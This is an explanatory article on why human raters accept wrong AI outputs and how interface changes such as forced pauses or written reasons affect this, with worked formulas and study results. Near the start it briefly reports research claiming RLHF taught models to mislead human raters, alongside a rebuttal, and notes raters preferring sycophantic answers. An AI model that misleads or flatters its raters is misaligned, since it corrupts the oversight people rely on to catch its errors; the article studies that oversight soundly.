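# Rating-interface interventions against over-acceptance of model outputs

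## How raters come to accept wrong model outputs

A rating interface is the screen on which a person, called a rater, judges an AI model's output. Companies and researchers collect these judgments in bulk to train models, measure their quality and catch faults in models already in use. Raters often accept outputs that are wrong. Designers try to prevent this with rating-interface interventions, which are changes to the screen or to the terms of the job, such as a compulsory pause before the rater can click or a rule that the rater answers the question before seeing the model's answer. Whether such a change can work depends on why raters accept wrong outputs, and researchers have more than one explanation.

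A rater's simplest task is to grade an answer as right or wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) draws on 150 hours of this work, covering computer programs and answers to reading questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. After this training, the raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they marked correct, rose by 24% on the questions and 18% on the programs. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced much of this rise to major bugs in the training set-up, and they found no evidence for the original claim when they corrected one of the experiments.

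Much of the feedback for RLHF comes from raters who see two responses and pick the better one. They can pick a wrong response because of its style. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that people sometimes prefer convincingly written sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear, over correct ones.

Other raters review labels or values that a model has filled in. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure "according to the AI" appeared above each table, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Workers caught 82% of the garbled numbers and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding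 the accounting rules, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters with web access fact-checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's model Gemini. Without AI help, they judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly.

### Two rating cases

A model's work can be either the output under review, which the rater has to judge, or a suggested judgment, which is an AI assistant's rating or label for something else the rater is judging. The fact-checking task included both. The Gemini sentence was under review, and in some versions of the experiment raters also saw an assistant's verdict on it. A pre-filled label can be either, depending on what raters are asked. Beck's workers had to say whether the AI's emissions figure was right, so the figure was under review. If they had been asked to find the emissions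 themselves, with the AI's figure shown alongside, the figure would have been a suggested judgment.

Interface designers have more control over a suggested judgment than over the output under review. They can withhold the suggestion, show it late or replace it with plain evidence, and can measure its effect by comparing raters who see it with raters who don't. The output itself has to appear at some point for raters to assess it. Much of the experimental evidence on over-acceptance concerns suggested judgments, often in tasks very different from rating text, and it is not obvious how far those results apply to outputs under review.

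In either case, the rater can make two kinds of error. Over-acceptance means accepting a wrong output or suggestion, and under-acceptance means rejecting a correct one. Suppose a rater checks 100 answers, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong, and approves 76 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Her over-acceptance rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and her under-acceptance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Her overall accuracy is a respectable 86%, even though she approved half of the wrong answers. Many papers call the two errors "overreliance" and "underreliance". Beck and colleagues call them "undercorrection" and "overcorrection", since their workers were correcting figures.

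### The pull of a suggestion

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, especially when that answer is plausible. Some annotation teams already try to prevent it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from multilingual text, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded their own, and cited anchoring as the reason.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. They mainly used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Annotators hired through the crowdwork site Prolific marked every label that fitted an excerpt. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label normally counted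 if at least three of them chose it.

One group worked unaided. The others saw labels GPT-4 had proposed, in one of three forms: a line of text headed "Suggested tags:", the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI:", or highlighting on the proposed labels in the answer form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and with a second set of conversations from Boston.

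Annotators often accepted the model's suggestions. The table shows the average share of the model's proposed labels that annotators also chose, at three levels of agreement. The unaided column compares GPT-4's list with labels from people who never saw it.

| Annotators who had to agree | Unaided | With GPT-4 suggestions | With Llama suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
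| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Telling annotators that the tags came from an AI did not protect them from over-accepting the tags. The overlap at the usual threshold was above 80% in all three forms. Highlighting the labels in advance produced the most unanimity, at 38%, compared with 8% without help. This makes agreement between annotators a less reliable sign of quality, because five people who have all read the same suggestion will agree more whether or not it is right.

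The suggestions also changed the labels enough that a health department reading them would get a different idea of why people got vaccinated. Unaided annotators found "Basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in four of the 200 excerpts. Annotators shown GPT-4's tags as text found it in 19.

Model scores also rose when raters saw the model's suggestions. Researchers often grade a model by comparing its labels with human labels. A common measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The scores rose because the human labels had moved closer to the models' labels, not because the models had improved.

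Annotators who saw GPT-4 suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for unaided annotators. Part of the extra time may come from a question that only the aided groups answered, about how helpful the suggestions were. Aided annotators reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators.

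The experiment provides limited evidence about over-acceptance in the strict sense, because nobody can say which of GPT-4's suggestions were wrong. The labels were a matter of interpretation, and agreement among unaided annotators was low to medium. Some suggestions may have been better than the crowd's own choices. Jain and colleagues had an answer key, so they could examine sentences that their AI assistant had got wrong with low confidence. On these sentences, raters who saw the assistant's verdict together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than raters with no assistant, while raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did not. A wrong suggestion can therefore make people do worse than they would have alone, at least when it comes with a verdict and an argument for it.

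### Following an aid that people know to be fallible

Aviation researchers observed the same behaviour long before language models existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student flew eight trials, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red range, the student had to press the correct button. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

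The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It failed to flag six and gave a wrong directive on the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught every failure by checking another part of the screen. On average they still followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and 23.1% followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

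The aided students still did better in total, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost them about six on the 12 where it failed. Roughly calculated, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on about one event in five and people behaved the same way. The total score is therefore a poor guide to whether people are checking. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the published version of the study, states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true for the events the aid missed but not for the total score.

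On average, the students thought the computer's directives were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the computer does not seem to explain why they followed it when it was wrong. Skitka then asked whether people in the simulator had looked at the gauges and disbelieved them, or had not looked. In three further studies, she described an emergency in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear plant, showed the computer's and gauges' readings side by side, and stated how reliable each was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the plant. The preference for the computer disappeared when people were shown both readings, and Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges.

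The students made these choices hypothetically, without using a joystick, so the results don't rule out that people sometimes see the contrary evidence and override it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, where someone follows an automated cue without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, where someone follows the cue despite knowing of that evidence. An interface that shows raters the evidence should help with weak bias but seems unlikely to help with strong bias, where the rater already has the evidence and gives the machine more weight.

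### Quick thinking or saved effort

One explanation for why raters do not check model outputs comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. A model's answer looks fluent and plausible, so the rater accepts it intuitively and never starts to deliberate. Anchoring would be one such mental shortcut. On this view, putting more information on the screen does little good, because the rater will not work through it. The interface has to interrupt the rater and prompt slow thinking. Cognitive forcing functions are based on this idea: they are steps at the moment of decision that make a person reason about the case.

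*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-acceptance is a strategic choice rather than the reflex described by the dual-process account. People weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer to them, perhaps without noticing, and accepting the AI's answer takes no effort. In five studies testing this idea, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations of the AI's answer did not reduce over-acceptance in easy mazes, but they did in hard ones, because following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Simpler explanations and higher pay for correct answers reduced over-acceptance further. If this account is right, designers should make checking easier or correct judgments more valuable to raters. Friction, meaning deliberately added steps or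 waits, would help only by removing the advantage of accepting without thought.

The results from tasks closer to rating are mixed. In one version of Beck's emissions task, workers who called a figure wrong had to type in the right one. They flagged fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones, as the effort account predicts, because the requirement made rejecting a figure more work than accepting it. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so total accuracy hardly changed. The same experiment gives less support to a simple version of the shortcut account, in which raters form a quick first impression of the AI and then rely on it. If they did, three wrong figures at the start should have made them more careful afterwards than three correct ones, but Beck and colleagues found no meaningful difference.

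Skitka's second simulator experiment, with 144 students, offers similar evidence. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive from the aid had no effect. The effort account predicts little benefit, because the word didn't make checking easier or better rewarded. It also evidently failed to trigger slow thinking. Teaching students beforehand about the errors people make with such aids reduced the average number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

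The effort account has the most trouble explaining the evidence on financial incentives. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10% and saw no improvement, though the bonus was small and workers were unlikely to win it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In the third, some participants received a bonus for each correct answer and immediate feedback on whether they were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender,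 study finds*, this raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Such a large change is hard to reconcile with the idea that acceptance is purely a reflex. But people still followed most of the faulty advice, and because the bonus and feedback came together, the result does not show which of them caused the change.

The two explanations probably overlap, since a mental shortcut is also a way of saving effort. Skitka has used both, telling Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that people like to take short cuts. Skitka added that people make less effort when they share a task, and may treat the computer as a colleague who shares the responsibility. If so, making raters personally answerable for their judgments should help. But some errors may persist even when raters are attentive and motivated. For example, a worker who does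 not understand the rules for counting emissions can approve a wrong figure no matter how long the interface makes them study it.

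## Measuring over-acceptance before and after a change

Before changing a rating interface, a team needs to know how often its raters accept wrong outputs and how much of this the interface causes. It can find out by testing raters on items whose correct judgments it already knows. It can then run the same test on the new interface.

### Setting a baseline

The team first draws a sample of outputs from the raters' ordinary work and establishes which are correct. Experts can check each output, or the team can write wrong ones itself, as Beck and colleagues did with emissions figures. With invented errors, the team knows the right answers for certain, but the errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. Beck's workers caught most of the garbled numbers but missed most of the accounting errors, so an average catch rate is hard to interpret without the proportion of each error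 type.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language model outputs can be partly correct or subjective. Sometimes a team can split a long answer into sentences and check each one, as Jain and colleagues did with Gemini's answers. But when raters choose the better of two poems, there is no known correct answer, so the error rates have no clear meaning.

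The team then randomly assigns raters to groups that judge the same items. One group uses the present interface and another works unaided. If the AI suggests a judgment, the unaided raters don't see it. If the task is to review the model's own answer, they instead answer the question themselves, for example by finding the emissions figure in the table. Their answers show how often people would have made the model's mistake without seeing it. If raters accept 64 of 100 wrong answers, and unaided raters give the same wrong answer to 40 of those questions, then seeing the model's answer accounts for about 24 of the 64 acceptances. The other 40 are probably due to the difficulty of the questions, and a pause or a warning will do less to prevent them.

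When the new interface is ready, one randomly chosen group of raters should use it while another uses the old one. Comparing this month's raters with last month's would mix up the effect of the interface with changes in the model, the items and the workforce.

Each group's results give its rates of over-acceptance and under-acceptance:

- Over-acceptance, O = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs judged
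- Under-acceptance, U = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs judged

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use these two definitions in *From Text to Trust* for people who receive an AI's recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies them to people reviewing an AI's work.

### Why total accuracy can mislead

If a is the share of outputs that are correct, a rater's accuracy on an accept-or-reject task is

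accuracy = a(1 − U) + (1 − a)(1 − O)

The term a(1 − U) is the share of all items that are correct and accepted, and (1 − a)(1 − O) is the share that are wrong and rejected.

Suppose a new interface cuts over-acceptance from 64% to 48%, as happened in one experiment on cognitive forcing functions. Suppose it also makes raters warier of all outputs, so that under-acceptance rises from 5% to 10% (figures assumed for illustration). The table shows the resulting accuracy when 75% of outputs are correct and when 95% are. The last row is for raters who accept everything.

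| | Over-acceptance | Under-acceptance | Accuracy if 75% are correct | Accuracy if 95% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old interface | 64% | 5% | 80.25% | 92.05% |
| New interface | 48% | 10% | 80.5% | 88.1% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 0% | 75% | 95% |

When 75% of outputs are correct, the new interface leads raters to catch four more wrong outputs in every 100 items and to reject 3.75 more correct ones, so a large change in behaviour barely affects accuracy. When 95% are correct, raters catch only 0.8 more wrong outputs per 100 items and reject 4.75 more correct ones, so accuracy falls. If a is the share of outputs that are correct, accuracy stays the same when the gain, (1 − a) × 0.16, equals the loss, a × 0.05. This happens at a = 0.16 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.76. The same interface would therefore raise accuracy slightly for a weak model and lower it for a good one, even if raters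 responded the same way to both.

At 95%, raters who accept everything are more accurate than raters using either interface, although they catch no errors. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If people cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, and the AI is right more than half the time, their expected accuracy rises as they accept more. A rise in accuracy can therefore mean that raters are checking less.

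They also give a hypothetical case in which two interventions have the same effect on accuracy for opposite reasons. The AI is right 70% of the time, and people start by accepting half its recommendations at random, which makes them 50% accurate. Both interventions raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people accept 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, so over-acceptance falls to zero and under-acceptance rises to 57%. With the second, they accept 90%, including every wrong one.

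The accuracy formula also gives both errors equal weight. This may be reasonable when ratings train a model, since a wrong acceptance rewards a bad answer and a wrong rejection penalises a good one. It is much less reasonable when accepted medical advice goes straight to patients and rejected advice goes to a second reviewer, because a wrong rejection then wastes a few minutes, while a wrong acceptance could injure someone. In the example with 95% correct outputs, the new interface produces about six extra wrong rejections for each extra error caught (4.75 ÷ 0.8). The interface is therefore worth using only if a wrong acceptance does at least about six times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

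Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using a variant of the F1 score when the errors differ in importance. The F0.5 score, for instance, gives a wrong acceptance four times the weight of a wrong rejection. In the example, this weight is still too small to favour the new interface, which scores 0.957 against 0.963 for the old one. Directly estimating the harm from each type of error is harder than using a standard formula, but it makes the judgment about harm explicit.

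A legal argument also supports weighting the errors unequally. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that because human oversight exists to reduce risk, overcorrecting an AI may suit that purpose better than undercorrecting it. The paper also warns that systematic overcorrection would introduce a new bias and could erode the benefits of using AI.

### Better judgment or more rejection

Over-acceptance can fall because raters have become better at recognising errors, or because they now reject more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for people who check AI outputs. It describes a rater with two numbers:

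- Sensitivity, d′ = Z(1 − O) − Z(U)
- Criterion, c = −½[Z(1 − O) + Z(U)]

Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. Sensitivity is zero when a rater rejects correct and wrong outputs equally often, and it rises as the rater tells them apart better. The criterion is the amount of evidence a rater needs before rejecting an output, so a rater with a lower criterion rejects more readily.

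In the worked example, sensitivity rises only from 1.29 to 1.33, while the criterion drops from 1.00 to 0.62. The raters have become more willing to reject outputs but barely better at telling good ones from bad. If under-acceptance had stayed at 5%, sensitivity would have risen to 1.70, a real improvement. Over-acceptance falls by the same amount in both cases, so reporting that fall alone cannot distinguish them.

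Experiments with people have found shifts towards rejection. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate consistently reduced over-acceptance compared with one that made recommendations, but it increased under-acceptance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to how a language model's advice appeared, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. The 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The changes reduced over-acceptance but generally did not improve people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice.

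An experiment on AI checkers produced a more extreme result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review recommendations, such as a restaurant that was supposed to meet a customer's criteria. Some recommendations contained a planted error. The researchers varied how much detail the reviewers saw about the steps supposedly taken to reach the recommendation. On average, the reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The two most advanced models barely changed. People may react differently, but the experiment shows that measuring only over-acceptance could miss the entire effect of a change in display.

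An interface can also change how much evidence people require without a detectable change in their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI help, and others used one of four interfaces based on GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. The three interfaces that included a recommendation lowered people's criterion, meaning the amount of evidence they needed to say the theme was present, by 0.19 to 0.34. The fourth, which let people explore the evidence without a recommendation, had no significant effect on the criterion. Because the criterion doesn't measure how readily people rejected the AI's advice, the result bears only indirectly on over-acceptance.

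Sensitivity can be low even when people are sceptical. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. People adopted AI advice that contradicted their own view in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, a sensitivity of only about 0.4. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, they lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. An intervention that made them more suspicious would probably have made them less accurate.

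### What agreement with the model leaves out

Many experiments report how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), participants received 12 loan applications with AI recommendations, eight of which were correct. Someone who followed only the eight correct recommendations would make no mistakes. Someone who followed all four wrong ones and four correct ones would get only a third of the decisions right, but both people would have an agreement rate of 67%.

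In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, reanalysed by Schoeffer and colleagues, participants followed the AI in 85.9% of decisions. Wrong acceptances made up 28.5% of all decisions, which may seem moderate but is close to the maximum possible, because the AI was wrong in only 32.6%. Participants accepted about 85% of the correct recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones, so they were not telling the two apart.

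The over-acceptance rate includes some agreement that the AI did not cause. A rater who would have given the same wrong answer without seeing the model's still counts as over-accepting. To separate such cases, researchers ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 reviewed studies did. They can then calculate how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong, and how often people who were wrong at first switched when the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis call these measures relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance.

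*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much each kind of mistake lowers a person's score. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI's answer, and compares the person's score with the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two answers in each case.

Suppose a rater and a model disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is right on each. Fifty are arithmetic problems, on which the model is right 90% of the time. The other fifty concern local events, on which it is right 30% of the time. Always following the model gives 60 correct answers, and never following it gives 40. The best policy is to follow it on arithmetic and ignore it on local events, which gives 80.

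A rater who follows the model on 70 questions, without regard to the subject, will on average get 54 right, 26 fewer than the best policy. Guo and colleagues split this shortfall by asking how well she could have done while still following the model 70 times. If she had followed it on all the arithmetic problems and on 20 of the questions about local events, she would have got 72 right. So eight of the 26 lost answers come from following the model too often, which they call reliance loss. The other 18 come from following it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. (They express both as fractions of the gap between 80 and 60, the most that combining the two sets of answers can add, which gives 0.4 and 0.9.)

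Making this rater more cautious would not help on its own. If she followed the model on 50 questions instead of 70, still ignoring the subject, she would have exactly the right level of reliance, but her score would fall to 50. She needs to learn which questions the model is good at, or to see evidence that lets her judge each answer.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal's team had suggested that this over-acceptance was why explanations of the AI's answers did not help. But following the AI too often accounted for very little of the loss in performance (reliance loss). Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). In another experiment, people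 predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Asking them for their own prediction before showing them the AI's prediction reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

The framework suits tasks with two competing answers and a clear score. It is harder to apply when a rater judges a long text without a competing answer in mind. It also needs the rater's own answer to every item, and asking for one may change how the rater treats the model's answer. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people can become anchored to their first guess. Sensitivity and the criterion need only the two error rates, so a team can calculate them for almost any accept-or-reject task.

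### How many judgments a test needs

Over-acceptance depends only on wrong outputs, so the number of wrong outputs in a test matters far more than its total size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 64% to 48%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ (0.64 − 0.48)² ≈ 150

judgments of wrong outputs. If 5% of ordinary outputs are wrong, each group has to judge about 3,000 items to encounter that many, and someone has to establish the correct judgment for all of them. Relying on total accuracy would be hopeless. Detecting the difference between 80.25% and 80.5% would take about 400,000 judgments per group.

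The main argument for planting errors in a test is that it reduces the number of judgments needed, and many teams also plant them in live work. The team still needs enough correct outputs to detect a rise in under-acceptance. Detecting an increase from 5% to 10% takes about 435 judgments of correct outputs in each group. Adding 150 judgments of wrong outputs brings the total to about 585 per group, compared with 3,000 without planted errors.

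These figures assume that judgments are independent, which is rarely true. Some raters accept nearly everything, like the students in Skitka's flight simulator who followed every wrong directive, and others are strict. Ten judgments from one rater therefore provide less information than ten judgments from different people. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of relevant judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. If each rater judges ten wrong outputs and the correlation is 0.1, each group needs 285 judgments instead of 150, or about 29 raters instead of 15.

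Judgments of the same item are also related, because some errors are harder to spot than others. If 50 raters each judge the same three wrong outputs, the team has 150 judgments but has learned about only three errors. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgments but only 19 tasks, so they clustered the judgments by task in their analysis.

A test in which a quarter of the outputs are wrong may also change how raters behave. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rely too much on a highly accurate system and too little on a less accurate one. Raters who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than usual, so the test may understate their usual over-acceptance. Comparing two interfaces is safer than relying on either rate alone because both groups see the same mix, although the size of the difference may not carry over exactly to ordinary work. To estimate accuracy in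 ordinary work, the team should use the measured error rates in the formula, but replace the test's share of correct outputs with the real one.

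## Making raters stop and think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions came to AI interfaces from medicine. A doctor who knows everything a case requires can still misdiagnose it because an early impression colours how they read later findings. Medical schools can warn students about this, and hospitals can also build a step into the diagnosis itself, such as a checklist of conditions to consider, a "diagnostic time-out" to review the case before settling it, or a requirement to rule out at least one alternative. Pat Croskerry wrote about cognitive forcing strategies for clinical decisions in 2003. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that studies of clinicians indicate that steps at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

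Skitka's flight simulator experiment had the opposite result. Teaching students about typical errors helped, but adding the word "Verify" to every directive did not. The students, though, could ignore the word and press the button anyway. A forcing function is meant to be harder to ignore because it changes what a person has to do before finishing the task.

Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions. Building on the dual-process account, they argued that people follow an AI according to their general opinion of its competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation can raise that opinion.

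### The meal experiment

Participants saw photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient that tasted similar. They made both choices from lists of about ten options, so someone guessing at random would find the carbohydrate source 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

A simulated AI offered suggestions in five of the six interfaces. In the plainest version, it listed the ingredients it had recognised and proposed four replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. A second version added a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure. The researchers compared these two explanation designs with three forcing designs:

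- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button to see it.
- Update: the participant answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: a message that the AI was processing the image stayed up for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

In the sixth interface, participants had no AI at all.

The AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main carbohydrate source and suggested replacing the next largest source, which in these meals was always a low-carbohydrate ingredient. Participants could catch such an error by comparing the photograph with the AI's list and noticing, for example, that rice was on the plate but not on the list.

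Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 199, after excluding 49 who repeatedly chose ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who had seen only some exploratory designs. Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two interfaces, and three of each 12 came with a wrong suggestion. The study paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes, plus a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch.

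| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | | | |
| Found the carbohydrate source | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| **Questions where the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Found the carbohydrate source | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose some other wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

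Forcing people to stop and think cut over-acceptance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. The share who chose a different wrong ingredient hardly changed, so most of those who stopped following the AI seem to have found the right one. But people without the AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these cases, and forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

The improvement is smaller when the measure covers the whole decision, including the replacement. Over-acceptance then fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance, although the share of right answers on these questions rose significantly, from 3% to 9%.

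Overall accuracy was no better with forcing than with explanations. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, participants found the carbohydrate source about 72% of the time with the explanation designs and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have made them reject a few more good suggestions. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 with forcing, and the criterion fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.2. People became somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad, but also more inclined to reject both. These figures are approximate because the published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted.

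The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well. Participants made 663 judgments of wrong suggestions across the five AI interfaces, or about 130 per interface. Detecting even a fall from 64% to 48% takes about 150 per group, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences between a click, a wait and a full answer.

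Vasconcelos and colleagues, who explain over-acceptance as a way of saving effort, suggest that forcing may have worked by making the task harder. The participants' ratings don't support this, since they found the task about as difficult with forcing (2.84 on a five-point scale) as with the explanation designs (2.86). They did, however, find the forcing interfaces more complex.

In all three forcing designs, participants saw the meal before the AI's answer, which may be the experiment's most important feature for rating work. Participants were not asked in any of the designs to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment as requiring this. A team can copy these designs when an assistant proposes a rating, but less easily when the rater has to judge the model's answer itself.

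The gain may also be smaller for raters. Buçinca and colleagues point out that some experiments ask people to predict what an AI will say, which itself makes them pay attention to the AI. Rating may have a similar effect, since a rater's whole job is to judge the output.

### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. They used a four-item questionnaire and split the participants at the median score.

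Among people high in need for cognition, forcing reduced over-acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57% and raised right answers from 8% to 29%. Among people low in it, right answers rose significantly, from 9% to 26%, but the drop in over-acceptance, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant. On the decision as a whole, only the high group improved significantly. The researchers concluded that forcing gives the most help to people who already do best, and could widen the gap between the two groups.

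The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The study tested each half separately and found a significant fall in only one, which does not show that the two falls differ. The falls were 20 and 13 points, well within each other's margin of error. The high group was also better at the task overall, finding the carbohydrate source 67% of the time against 44% for the low group, so the questionnaire may partly have measured skill. A rating team can measure skill directly, using items with known answers.

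More surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking over-accepted more with the explanation designs, at 77% compared with 50% for people who enjoy it less. The low group was no better at finding the right ingredient, but it chose some other wrong ingredient more often (38% of the time, compared with 16% in the high group). Enjoying thinking evidently did little to prevent over-acceptance when the interface showed people a ready answer.

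Forcing could in principle adapt to the person. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a system, from the same Harvard group, that uses probe questions to estimate how heavily someone will rely on the AI and intervenes more where needed. Buçinca and colleagues suggested saving the strongest forcing for the small share of cases where it seems likely to improve the decision.

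### Asking for a written reason

Raters have to see the output they are judging, but an interface can ask them for a reason before it accepts their verdict. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tried this in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for revising each draft, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The other three recommended an irrelevant data source, misinterpreted possible results, or suggested a structure unsuited to a proposal.

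One group of 65 students clicked to accept or reject each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Both groups saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

Students who only clicked accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who wrote reasons accepted 41%. The drop was significant for each of the four flaws. The first group accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and the second accepted 86%, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, while the criterion fell only from about 0.6 to 0.4. Writing reasons mainly made students better at telling good suggestions from bad, a better result than forcing achieved in the meal experiment.

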